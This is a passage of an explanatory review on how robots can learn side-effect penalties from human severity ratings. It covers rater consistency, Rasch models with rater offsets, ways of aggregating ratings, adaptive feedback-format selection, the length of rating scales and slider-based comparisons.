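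MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Any positive feedback then strengthens the action, so the robot in the example would have kept still. But a purely relative judgement doesn't give a planner a penalty it can use. If a robot always breaks the vase on the carpet, breaking it again is no worse than usual, so the relative score is zero. The people in the experiment also didn't follow this model exactly, since they gave −18.3 rather than zero to a dog that repeated its earlier behaviour.

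The experiment may overstate the problem for severity ratings. Its participants were teaching with rewards and punishments, so it made sense for them to encourage improvement. Someone rating how badly a vase is damaged has less reason to consider the robot's past behavior. It would still be prudent to ask raters about the damage rather than the robot, and to show them the clips in random order.

### Which points on the scale are steadiest?

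Raters should be more consistent at the ends of a scale than in the middle, because a middle label has a threshold on each side and an end label has only one. Ordinal regression, which models ratings as perceived harm compared with thresholds, gives a rough estimate of the difference. In the earlier example with thresholds at 0 and 2, a rater who rates an effect with harm 1, in the middle of "mild", twice has a 36% chance of giving the same label both times. For an effect with harm −1 or 3, one unit beyond the nearest threshold, the chance is 59%, and it approaches 100% for more extreme effects.

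Human data loosely fit this pattern. Mishra and colleagues found that, for East Asian raters, the share of images that experts judged unsafe did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3. These raters still separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did. So their middle scores were less informative about severity than they appear. However, the experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which can't show whether an image scored 4 was worse than one scored 3 if the experts judged both unsafe.

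One image in the same study, generated from a request for a stubbed toe with "nothing gory", shows how raters can spread across neighbouring scores:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 1 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Two of these 35 raters, picked at random, would give the same score 26% of the time and scores within one point of each other 70% of the time. The researchers chose this image to illustrate disagreement, so raters would probably disagree less about a typical image.

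Ratings at the ends of the scale are not always consistent. The raters who moved from 100 to 0 on the reactor request, or from 10 to 100 on a greeting, crossed all or most of the scale. Such errors may come from misreading or inattention rather than a close call, and a model based on small errors around a threshold will handle them badly. Studies also tend to report one consistency figure for the whole scale, which hides how often people repeat each label. A table of first answers against second answers would show this.

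A rare confusion between ratings can change the penalty more than a common one. With penalties of 1 for mild and 10 for severe, confusing "none" with "mild" changes the penalty by 1, while confusing "mild" with "severe" changes it by 9. A designer using those penalties should mainly check how consistently raters separate "mild" from "severe", even if they hesitate more often between "none" and "mild".

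### What is missing for physical side effects

None of these studies measured how consistently people grade physical damage by a robot. Yu and colleagues' raters judged progress towards a button, and Kharyal and colleagues' judged the quality of movements. The green squares in the virtual dog study resemble a side effect, but nothing was damaged. The closest physical evidence is Li and colleagues' exoskeleton experiment, in which wearers rated their own comfort and the labels were very noisy.

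Damage could be easier to grade than movement, because a broken vase is visible and has a replacement cost. It could also be harder, because a camera may not show a hairline crack and two people may value the same vase very differently. A designer could test this with little effort by mixing 40 repeated clips into a rating session, with enough examples of each label, and tabulating the first ratings against the second. If raters actually agreed with themselves 75% of the time, the estimate would usually be within 13 percentage points of that figure. Raters probably wouldn't notice the repeats. When Yu and colleagues asked three robotics experts whether they had noticed that every clip appeared twice, all three said no.

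## How can a learner allow for raters who use the scale differently?

A learner can estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it if the raters have graded some of the same effects. But ratings alone don't show whether a strict rater uses "severe" more freely or minds the damage more.

Suppose two people agree that these accidents run from least to most harmful, but start saying "severe" at different points.

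| Accident | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Mean penalty (mild 5, severe 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rim chips | mild | mild | 5 |
| The vase cracks | severe | mild | 7.5 |
| The handle breaks off | severe | mild | 7.5 |
| The vase shatters | severe | severe | 10 |

If both people grade every accident, their disagreement is useful because the mean separates a crack from a chip and from a shattered vase, which neither person's labels do alone. If they grade different accidents, the learner can rank those accidents in the wrong order. For example, if only the strict rater sees the crack and only the lenient one sees the broken handle, the learner stores 10 for the crack and 5 for the handle, even though the broken handle is worse.

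### The mean, the median and the majority vote

With more raters, the usual remedy is to combine their labels into one. Suppose seven people grade a scratched table: three say "none", two say "mild" and two say "severe".

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote (most common label) | none |
| Median | mild |
| Mean, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10 | 4.3 |
| Mean, with penalties of 0, 1 and 10 | 3.1 |

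The vote doesn't use the order of the labels, so "none" wins although four of the seven people saw some harm. The median uses the order but would stay the same if both "severe" raters had said "mild". The mean uses every label, but calculating it requires numerical penalties that no one has yet justified. With penalties of 0, 1 and 10, the two "severe" labels account for 91% of the total.

All three rules also depend on who is on the panel. With three raters, the vote or median will call the cracked vase mild if two are lenient and severe if two are strict. Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't help if the pool as a whole is lenient or strict.

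Rating-based reinforcement learning has the same weakness because, as Wu and colleagues describe, it sets its class boundaries from the proportions of the labels. If one rater calls 40% of clips severe and another calls 10% of an equal number severe, the pooled boundary puts 25% of clips in that class, which matches neither rater. *PEBS* (2026) similarly objects that chatbot reward models trained on pooled scores from 0 to 100 fit an average rater who matches no actual rater.

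### An offset or separate thresholds for each rater

Ordinal regression needs only one more term to allow for strictness:

P(rater r gives effect n a label of at most k) = logistic(θₖ + aᵣ − hₙ).

Here hₙ is the harm of effect n, θₖ is the threshold just above label k, and aᵣ is rater r's *offset*. A positive offset raises all of that person's thresholds, so it takes more harm to make them say "severe". With thresholds at 0 and 2, an effect with harm 2 gets these labels:

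| Rater | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (offset −1) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Average (offset 0) | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Lenient (offset 1) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

A single offset moves every threshold by the same amount, but the two people in the vase example agree about where "mild" begins and differ only about "severe". The designer can allow for this by replacing θₖ + aᵣ with θᵣₖ, a separate threshold for each rater and label. This requires more data, and if a rater never says "severe", the learner can infer only that their top threshold is high.

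The best-known model with rater offsets is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which the measurement researcher John Linacre developed in the late 1980s for exams with human judges. It compares neighbouring labels:

ln [P(label k) / P(label k − 1)] = hₙ − dᵢ − aᵣ − τₖ.

The "facets" are the thing being rated, the question and the rater. The new term dᵢ is the difficulty of question i, which is high if only extreme cases get a high answer, and τₖ is the threshold between labels k − 1 and k. The Rasch literature calls aᵣ the rater's "severity", because a severe examiner gives low marks. This name is confusing on a scale of harm, where a rater with high "severity" tends to rate things as less severe.

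Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used a version with separate thresholds for each rater. This version can detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale, because their thresholds are far apart and the middle labels cover almost everything.

### Why raters must share some items

Suppose one group of raters grades accidents in the kitchen and another grades accidents in the hall. Adding 1 to every kitchen accident's harm and 1 to every kitchen rater's offset leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels whether the kitchen accidents were worse or the kitchen raters stricter. One accident graded by both groups resolves this ambiguity in principle, but a single noisy label gives a poor estimate of the difference between the groups' offsets.

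The links can be indirect. If Ana and Ben both grade one accident, and Ben and Carla both grade another, the model can compare Ana with Carla. But even a large dataset may not be fully connected. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British clinical exam for doctors, placed all the examiners on one scale using 142,030 marks. When the researchers used only two consecutive sittings, the data split into 19 unconnected groups. Uto (2020) notes in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that the accuracy of such comparisons depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the groups share.

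Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's results show how much can depend on these links. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given, on seven-point scales, to news summaries from 19 sources. T5 had the highest average score of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

This new ranking is weak evidence. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source, because a joint model had identification problems, so the zero points may not match across sources. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A harsh rater would therefore lower every source's average by a similar amount, so correcting for harshness should change the ranking little. A robot designer can limit the effect of harsh raters in the same way, by having every rater grade every type of accident.

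A rater who has graded only a few items may also seem strict by chance. *PEBS* handles this through *shrinkage*, which pulls each person's estimated adjustment towards the group's. In a simple version, the learner multiplies a rater's raw offset by

B / (B + E/n),

where B is the variance of true offsets between raters, E is the error variance of one rating, and n is the number of ratings. If B is 1 and E is 4, someone with a raw offset of 2 gets an adjusted offset of 1 after four ratings and 1.8 after 36.

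### Building one scale for hate speech

The Measuring Hate Speech project turned ordinal answers into an interval scale. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, collected about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They asked ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised a group or called for violence, rather than only whether it was hateful. Most questions had five ordered answers.

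The researchers assigned comments in a way that linked the raters. Each paid online worker graded 26 comments, including six from a reference set that covered different levels of hatefulness. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, while every other comment went to four workers. The researchers confirmed that all the raters and comments formed one connected network.

The Rasch model then estimated a score for each comment, a difficulty for each question and an offset for each worker. Question difficulties ran from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls for genocide. Kennedy and colleagues point out that workers with different offsets *should* give different answers about the same comment. The model relies on each worker being consistent, so low agreement between workers doesn't by itself mean bad data. Kennedy and colleagues also gave each worker's offset to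 the neural network that predicted the answers, so that it could learn from a strict worker's labels without copying the strictness. A robot's reward model could also take each rater's offset as an input.

The resulting distances were far from equal. Among the project's example comments, a dehumanising one scored 1.51, a violent one 2.55 and a genocidal one 2.69. The average scores for violent and genocidal comments were also close, and the researchers considered merging the two levels. The zero point is arbitrary, as in any ordinal regression, so these scores can't be used directly as penalties.

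Kennedy and colleagues also cut the answer options for the questions on violence, genocide, dehumanisation and status from five to two, because people hadn't used the finer distinctions consistently. They excluded 31.6% of the 11,143 workers, mostly for signs of careless answering but some for an extreme offset. Excluding people for their offset is harder to defend, because the model was designed to allow for strict and lenient people.

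Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer the same questions. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. When the researchers built a scale from the models' answers alone, it ordered the comments much as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.92), but it spaced the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart. A designer who replaces human raters with a language model could therefore get the ratio between severe and mild harms wrong even if their order is right.

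The models' thresholds for these three questions were also out of order. If the threshold between "none" and "mild" is 2 and the one between "mild" and "severe" is 0, there is no level of harm at which "mild" is the most likely answer. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so high agreement doesn't show that every label on a scale works.

### Wang and Shah's result on arbitrary scales

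Rasch models assume that raters differ in simple ways. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each rater turns an item's true value into a score through an unknown function that always gives a better item a higher score. An opponent may even choose the functions to make the problem as hard as possible. Many researchers believed that under these conditions only each rater's ranking was informative.

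In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings can't do better than guessing. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule for interpreting the scores is always better than guessing either. With any even number of raters, half for each item, choosing the item with the higher mean or median score can also fail.

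A rule that includes some chance always succeeds more than half the time. If the scores are y₁ and y₂, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2,

where w is an increasing function such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). It trusts large differences more than small ones.

For example, suppose a strict rater would score a shattered vase 9 for harm and a cracked one 8, while a lenient rater would score them 3 and 2. If the strict rater scores the shattered vase and the lenient rater scores the cracked one, the scores are 9 and 2, and the rule correctly picks the shattered vase as worse with probability 0.94. If the raters swap vases, the shattered vase scores 3 and the cracked one 8, and the probability falls to 0.08. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 51% of the time overall.

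The advantage exists because a correct difference is always larger in size than a misleading one. Shattered minus cracked is either 9 − 2 = 7 or 3 − 8 = −5. These add up to (9 − 8) + (3 − 2), the sum of the gaps each rater puts between the two vases, which is positive whatever scales they use.

Scores can beat rankings, but the gain may be tiny. When raters share a scale, the rule is also less accurate than simply trusting the higher score. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters were perfectly calibrated, and about 9% fewer when one added a constant to every score. Always trusting the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and done no better than guessing in the second.

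The theorem applies to scores fine enough to separate any two items. With three severity labels, the same argument works if at least one of the two raters would give the two effects different labels, but it shows only which effect is probably worse, not by how much. A designer who can choose who grades what will learn far more by having both raters grade both vases.

### Examples, practice and rescaling

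Concrete descriptions of the labels should help, though the evidence is thin. Kennedy and colleagues suspected that answers such as "strongly agree" were too vague and expected clearer options to reduce the differences between raters, but hadn't tested this. The people who scored the news summaries worked from written descriptions of several points on each scale, and their agreement was still only poor to moderate. It was highest for factual accuracy, where a rule capped the score at 5 if the summary contained anything the article didn't support. Similarly, raters can apply "severe" to a robot's side effects more easily if it's defined as "the object can't be repaired" than if it's defined as "very bad".

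Shared reference items can reveal changes in raters over time as well as differences between them. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the assumption in standard Rasch models that each rater has one constant offset. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets the offset change from one period to the next. If raters grade a few reference clips again at the start of each session, a learner can use such a model to distinguish a rater who has become stricter from a robot that has become clumsier.

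In calibration rounds, raters grade practice items and compare their answers with an agreed standard. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among highly trained scorers of major exams. Many of those scorers do this work as a career, so a ten-minute practice round for robot owners may achieve much less.

Designers can also rescale each person's scores, usually by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This raised agreement slightly in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study. But John Langford, who ran the programme of a major machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful", as Wang and Shah report. Rescaling assumes that everyone saw equally good items. If one person watched the clips with the most breakages, rescaling will treat their accurate reports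 of heavy damage as strictness. Subtracting an average also gives each rater's "none" a different value, but the planner needs "none" to be zero for everyone.

The designer can't make any of these corrections after discarding the raters' identities. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns that dropping this information from a dataset erases patterns in how individuals label. It also recommends recording an unclear case separately from a negative judgement. For side effects, the designer should never record "I couldn't see" as a rating of "none".

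### Error or a difference in values?

A single offset can't represent someone who is strict about one kind of harm and lenient about another. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for such patterns in the hate speech data. They estimated each worker's offset twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. For the median Black worker, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people with the same estimated hatefulness. For the median white worker, the ratio was 0.97. The ratio varied widely among individuals in both groups.

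The researchers call this difference "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because "bias" would imply that one group departs from a correct answer. A model can account for it with an extra term for each combination of rater and type of harm. For example, a toddler's parent may be strict about broken glass but relaxed about scratched furniture.

Repeated ratings help separate such differences from error. If the parent calls broken glass severe every time and can explain why, the label isn't a mistake. But raters who consistently differ may still disagree only about what a word means. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns in people's answers about hate speech varied with age and personality, but cautioned that these patterns don't directly show how their beliefs differ.

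A designer can ask a question outside the rating scale to find out whether raters use the labels differently or disagree about how bad a side effect is. Suppose one person calls a cracked vase severe and another calls it mild, and the designer asks each of them how many extra moves the robot should make to avoid the crack. If both say 12, they differ only in how they use the labels, and the model should remove the difference. If one says 20 and the other says 4, they differ in how much they mind the crack, and a model that removes the difference will misrepresent at least one of them.

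### Shared or personal penalties

Suppose three people share a house and one of them owns a vase. The owner would accept 20 extra moves by the robot to save it, and the other two would accept 4 each. Avoiding the vase takes a detour of 8 moves, so the robot breaks it if the penalty is the median, 4, and takes the detour if the penalty is the mean, 9.3. Because the three numbers are sincere, the median gives no weight to how much the owner minds. The median would be a sensible choice if the numbers were noisy estimates of the same quantity.

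Voting can also override the people best placed to judge a harm. In Mishra and colleagues' study of AI-generated images, Latinx and Black raters' scores tracked experts' judgements of bias most closely. A majority vote in a pool with few such raters would mostly discard their judgements.

The case for one shared penalty is strongest when a robot affects people who gave no ratings, such as visitors or passers-by. An owner who doesn't mind splashing pedestrians shouldn't be able to set that penalty close to zero. A shared penalty also uses everyone's ratings, and the manufacturer can test one pattern of behaviour instead of thousands.

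Personal penalties make more sense for damage to the owner's belongings. The survey of household robots found wide differences in tolerance, and nobody else loses much if one owner wants a slow, careful robot and another wants a fast one. A reasonable compromise is to let owners set the penalties for their own property and keep a shared minimum for harm to others.

A robot needs ratings from each owner to learn personal penalties, and a new owner has given almost none. With shrinkage, the robot can start with the average penalty and move towards the owner's as ratings arrive. This takes longest for owners who differ most from the average. Someone with many heirlooms could lose several before the estimate becomes accurate, so the robot should ask new owners directly which objects matter most to them.

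## Is a finer scale worth the extra effort?

A third label usually seems worth adding. Raters need it only for the actions they reject, and it can stop a robot from choosing the worse of two harms. The case for a long scale is weaker, because each extra label adds less than the one before and people's inconsistency soon cancels the gain. Researchers have tested these questions mostly in simulation, and hardly anyone has measured how much extra effort a severity label takes.

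### How much information a severity label adds

Information theory measures an answer by the uncertainty it removes, in *bits*. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. If one of them has probability p, a reliable answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose a rater rejects one action in ten. Reliable approval then carries H(0.1) = 0.47 bits per query, since the learner could have guessed most of the answers.

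Now suppose that half of the rejected actions are mild and half are severe, and that the rater also labels the severity of each one. If the rater swaps the two labels with probability e, each severity label carries 1 − H(e) bits.

| Severity labels swapped | Bits added per rejected action | Bits added per query |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The last column shows almost no gain from severity labels because it averages over all queries, and nine in ten need no severity label. Each label the rater does give adds 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate, slightly more than an approval. At a 30% error rate, a label adds only about a quarter as much information as an approval.

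### When a fraction of a bit changes the plan

The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how useful the answer is. Suppose a robot must take one of two equally long routes, one with a vase on carpet in the way and the other with a vase on hard floor. After plain approval, the learner stores both breakages as severe, even though one is mild, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route. If the penalty is 5 for a mild breakage and 10 for a severe one, a robot that picks at random has an average penalty of 7.5.

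Suppose instead that a rater has labelled each kind of breakage once, swapping "mild" and "severe" 10% of the time. With probability 0.81 both labels are right, and the robot takes the carpet route. With probability 0.18 exactly one is wrong, so the labels match and the robot picks a route at random. With probability 0.01 both are wrong, and it takes the hard-floor route. Overall, the robot breaks the vase on the hard floor 10% of the time, and its average penalty falls to 5.5. If 30% of labels are swapped, the average is 6.5. Even these labels, which add only 0.01 bits per query, save one unit of penalty on every trip.

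In other situations, even a perfect severity label doesn't change what the robot does. If the robot adds these penalties to a penalty of 1 per move, it will take a four-move detour to avoid either kind of breakage, but it won't take a twelve-move detour for either. The label changes the decision only when the detour adds between five and ten moves. A designer with little rating time should therefore ask about severity where the robot can't easily avoid harm, and ask only for approval elsewhere.

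### Letting the robot choose the question

Anand and Saisubramanian built a method on a similar idea. In *adaptive feedback selection*, the robot decides which states to ask about and which format to use. Each format produces its own mixture of labels:

| Format | What the person does | What the learner stores |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | accepts or rejects an action | none or severe |
| Annotated approval | also labels each rejected action | none, mild or severe |
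| Corrections | replaces an unacceptable action with a better one | none for the replacement, severe for every other action in that state |
| Annotated corrections | also labels the robot's unacceptable action | mild or severe for that action |
| Ranking | picks the safer of two actions | none for one, severe for the other |
| Demonstration | shows a safe action | severe for the robot's action if it differs |

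The 2024 versions of the method could also use a person's gaze, treating actions that lead away from where the person is looking as unacceptable.

This coding can add serious errors to the data even when the person makes none. If both actions in a ranking query are harmless, the simulated rater picks one at random and the learner stores the other as severe. If both are severe, the learner stores one as harmless.

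The robot works in rounds:

1. It groups states with similar features. In the main tests there were three groups.
2. It samples some states from each group, with more from groups where the latest feedback differed most from the model's earlier predictions.
3. It chooses a format and asks about all the sampled states.
4. It retrains the model that predicts severity, and starts again until it has used up its budget or the predictions match the feedback closely enough.

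In the 2026 version, the robot measures the difference in step 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted and observed shares of each label in a state. Suppose the model predicted "none" for all four actions in a state, and feedback then shows that one is severe. The predicted shares of none, mild and severe are 1, 0 and 0, and the observed shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Strictly, the divergence is infinite because the model gave "severe" a share of zero, so a working program presumably replaces zeros with small numbers. The divergence is then still large, so the robot asks more questions about similar states.

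A bigger problem is that comparing shares ignores which action is severe. If the model predicts that moving left is severe when it is actually moving right that is severe, the shares are identical and the divergence is zero. The robot would then not ask again about that state, even though it is about to break something.

### The formula for choosing a format

In step 3, the robot picks the format f with the highest value of

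ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the burden on them, t is the number of the current round, and n_f is how often the robot has received that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received.

V_f is harder to interpret. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) defined it as a divergence between the feedback and the model's predictions, with lower values better, so it belongs in the denominator. In a later version that year, they renamed it "information gain" and wrote that the robot maximises it, but still divided by it. Read literally, this formula gives a format a lower score the more the robot learns from it. If two formats each have a 0.6 chance of an answer and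 a cost of 7, a V_f of 0.5 gives a first term of 0.17, while a V_f of 2 gives 0.04.

The original definition makes more sense because the robot calculates V_f after retraining. A low value means the model now reproduces the feedback. But V_f is also low when the feedback only confirms what the model already predicted, so the formula can favor questions with obvious answers.

The formula also needs a cost for each format, and the researchers chose these costs themselves in the simulations. The 2024 workshop paper set the cost at 9 for approval and 7 for annotated approval, and the probability of getting an answer at 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. Yet annotated approval requires the same response as approval plus a severity label. Because the lower cost for annotated approval is built into the simulation, the results can't show whether the label is worth the extra effort.

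### Do severity labels improve what the robot learns?

Anand and Saisubramanian found that approval and annotated approval performed similarly across their simulated tasks, and that both needed many queries. This looks like evidence against severity labels. The workshop paper's detailed results make it less convincing. They show how often a model trained on each format predicted the right severity:

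| Task | Approval | Annotated approval | Corrections | Annotated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases, harm avoidable | 74% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Vases, harm unavoidable | 69% | 69% | 77% | 96% |
| Box-pushing, harm avoidable | 62% | 62% | 70% | 92% |

Approval and annotated approval have identical printed scores in every task, and both scored zero at recognising mild effects. For plain approval this is inevitable, because the learner never stores the label "mild". Annotated approval supplies that label, and the vase model has only two features to learn from, so a few examples should have been enough. Either the random queries found too few mild effects to change any prediction, or the labels never reached the model. Either way, the result is little evidence of how useful severity labels are once a learner has them.

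Corrections provide a better comparison. Adding severity labels to them raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points and the F1 score for mild effects from zero to between 0.89 and 1. But the simulated raters labeled severity accurately, so people's labels would probably help less.

Better predictions also didn't always lead to better behaviour. Agents that learned from plain corrections already avoided side effects well, with relatively little feedback, in all three tasks, as they had in the early planning experiments.

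Adaptive selection as a whole did about as well as the alternatives or better. One alternative, a reward-inference method by Ghosal and colleagues, chooses formats according to how reliably a person answers in each. In the vase rooms where some harm was unavoidable, the two methods caused similar numbers of mild effects per run, 0.7 and 0.8, but adaptive selection caused 1.3 severe effects compared with 5.1. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute this to the other method's failure to fully represent the difference between mild and severe penalties. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to severity labels alone.

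In the later 2024 tests, this caution raised the cost of reaching the goal in the vase rooms. The agent with adaptive selection had an average cost of 63, compared with 54 for an agent that knew the true penalties and 36 for one that ignored side effects. Some of its detours were evidently longer than the true penalties justified. In a navigation task, where driving over grass was a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles was a severe one, its cost was 49, compared with 51 for the fully informed agent.

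### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and Saisubramanian's 2026 article added a study in which 30 human participants taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles. The researchers counted a collision as severe if the arm hit something fragile while carrying the box, and as mild if it hit something fragile while carrying the toy or something sturdy while carrying the box.

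The researchers assigned those severity labels themselves when they scored the results. Participants could give feedback through approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations, all without annotations. The study shows that people can teach a robot in several formats, but it doesn't test whether they can grade harm or whether those grades would help the robot.

| Method | Average penalty | Standard error |
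|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |

The large gap between the first and last rows suggests that choosing good states mattered a great deal. The advantage over reward inference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Reward inference's standard error of zero means that it produced a penalty of exactly 5 for every participant, equivalent to one mild collision.

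Participants rated the workload of each format on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval was the lightest at 2.11 and demonstrations the heaviest at 2.62. No other difference between two formats was significant. Before the main test, participants had also rated how much effort each format took and how likely they would be to answer in it. Including annotated approval in that session would have provided the missing measure of how much effort a severity label takes. An earlier pilot with 12 people in a simulated grid produced favourable impressions of the robot's questions, but these don't show how much effort a label takes either.

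### From two to eight rating classes

Rating-based reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of scale length, because the designer can change the number of classes and keep everything else the same. White and colleagues did this with simulated raters on two tasks, running each setting ten times. For Walker, more classes gave better results, and five or six classes beat learning from pairwise comparisons. For Quadruped, two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding more made results worse.

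White and colleagues suspect the decline came from the boundaries between classes, which they placed at equal intervals across the range of possible returns. The simulated raters made no mistakes, so human error can't explain it. Equal intervals can waste many labels. If every clip early in training earns less than 15% of the maximum, a scale with six equal classes puts them all in the lowest one, and the learner gets no information about which clips were better. Ten classes would separate some of them.

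The algorithm itself may also penalise long scales. Suppose the classes are equally wide, RbRL's consistency setting k is 30, and a clip's return lies exactly in the centre of the middle class. The model's probability that the rater chooses that class is:

| Number of classes | Probability of the middle class |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 9 | 34% |

If k stays the same, the modeled raters become much less consistent as the scale gets longer, even if the real raters never make a mistake. To keep the probability steady, the designer would have to raise k roughly in proportion to the square of the number of classes. Comparing scale lengths at a fixed k therefore tests the choice of k as well as the scale.

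This makes the only test with a person harder to interpret. One of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, Cheetah, on scales with two to eight classes, and trained three agents for each scale. The agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to attach a meaning to each point on an overly long scale. That is plausible, but one expert who knew the purpose of the test may not rate clips as robot owners would, and with only three agents per scale, the differences could be due to chance. The algorithm could also have caused the drop at eight classes.

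Results from R4, which needs no class boundaries, make the second explanation more likely. Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of classes for the robot arm Reacher, again with simulated ratings. RbRL's results depended heavily on the number, while R4's hardly changed. A designer who uses R4 can therefore probably choose the scale to suit the raters, although this was one task with error-free labels. People in the R4 study chose six or seven classes on average and reported a low workload, but they were rating movement quality and may not distinguish as many degrees of damage.

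### Fourteen ratings a minute

People can give ratings faster than comparisons. White and colleagues had 20 people without relevant expertise each spend 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, so a comparison took 62% longer, which isn't surprising because it involves two clips. Per clip, comparing was faster, at about 3.4 seconds compared with 4.3.

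The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding. But the participants rated every clip as either "good" or "bad", so the study in effect compared approval of single clips with choices between pairs. It did not measure how demanding longer scales are, and a rater who has to decide between "mild" and "severe" may well need more than 4.3 seconds.

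### Saying how much worse

Comparisons can also use a finer scale. In a *graded comparison*, a person says which option is better and by how much. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used a 21-position slider, from −1 (strongly prefer the second trajectory) to 1 (strongly prefer the first) in steps of 0.1. It compared the slider with a choice of three answers (the first, the second, or "about equal").

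The learner assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a limit beyond which the person moves the slider all the way to the end. A position between the ends shows how large the difference is relative to the differences in the person's other answers, while a plain choice shows only which reward is higher. A designer needs this kind of information to find out how much worse "severe" is than "mild".

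In a simulated driving task with ten features, 20 slider answers gave a better estimate of the reward than 20 choices. On a measure where 1 means the estimated feature weights have the correct proportions, the slider raised the score from 0.77 to 0.86 when the learner picked the most informative questions, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when it picked them at random. The agent's behaviour improved less because it had little room to improve. With the most informative questions, the agent earned 97% of the best possible reward with choices and 100% with the slider.

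Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot brought a drink to a customer. Models trained on slider answers predicted new answers significantly better than models trained on three-answer choices, but the new answers also came from sliders, which may have favoured the slider models. Participants' ratings of the robot's final behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two formats. Participants found the three-answer choice slightly easier than the slider and no less expressive.

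The slider answers were also noisy. For the human studies, the researchers set the standard deviation of the error at 0.35, or three and a half steps, after a pilot. Suppose an owner's true position is 0.2 when comparing an intact vase with a mild breakage, and 0.8 when comparing it with a severe one. The severe effect is then four times as bad. A single answer about the mild breakage could easily fall between −0.15 and 0.55, so a ratio based on single answers would be meaningless. Averaging 25 independent answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 and puts the ratio roughly between 3 and 6, before counting the error in the average for the severe breakage. The slider can also fail to separate a catastrophe from a serious accident, because both can be placed at its end.

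### Why a noisy label can still be better than a coarse one

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer finer labels. In its setup, people compare two chatbot answers, and each label is treated as an estimate of the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Binary labels are 0 and 1, a three-level scale adds 0.5 for a tie, and a five-level scale adds 0.25 and 0.75. The central assumption is that the labels are right on average, whichever scale people use.

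Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. The labels can average 0.8 on each scale as follows:

| Scale | Labels and their probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 |
| Three levels | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 |

All three scales lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but finer labels are better when data is limited because each one is closer to the true value. In this example, about 16 binary labels are needed to match the precision of one five-level label. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage, and in their experiments finer feedback produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Including some ties in the training data also helped.

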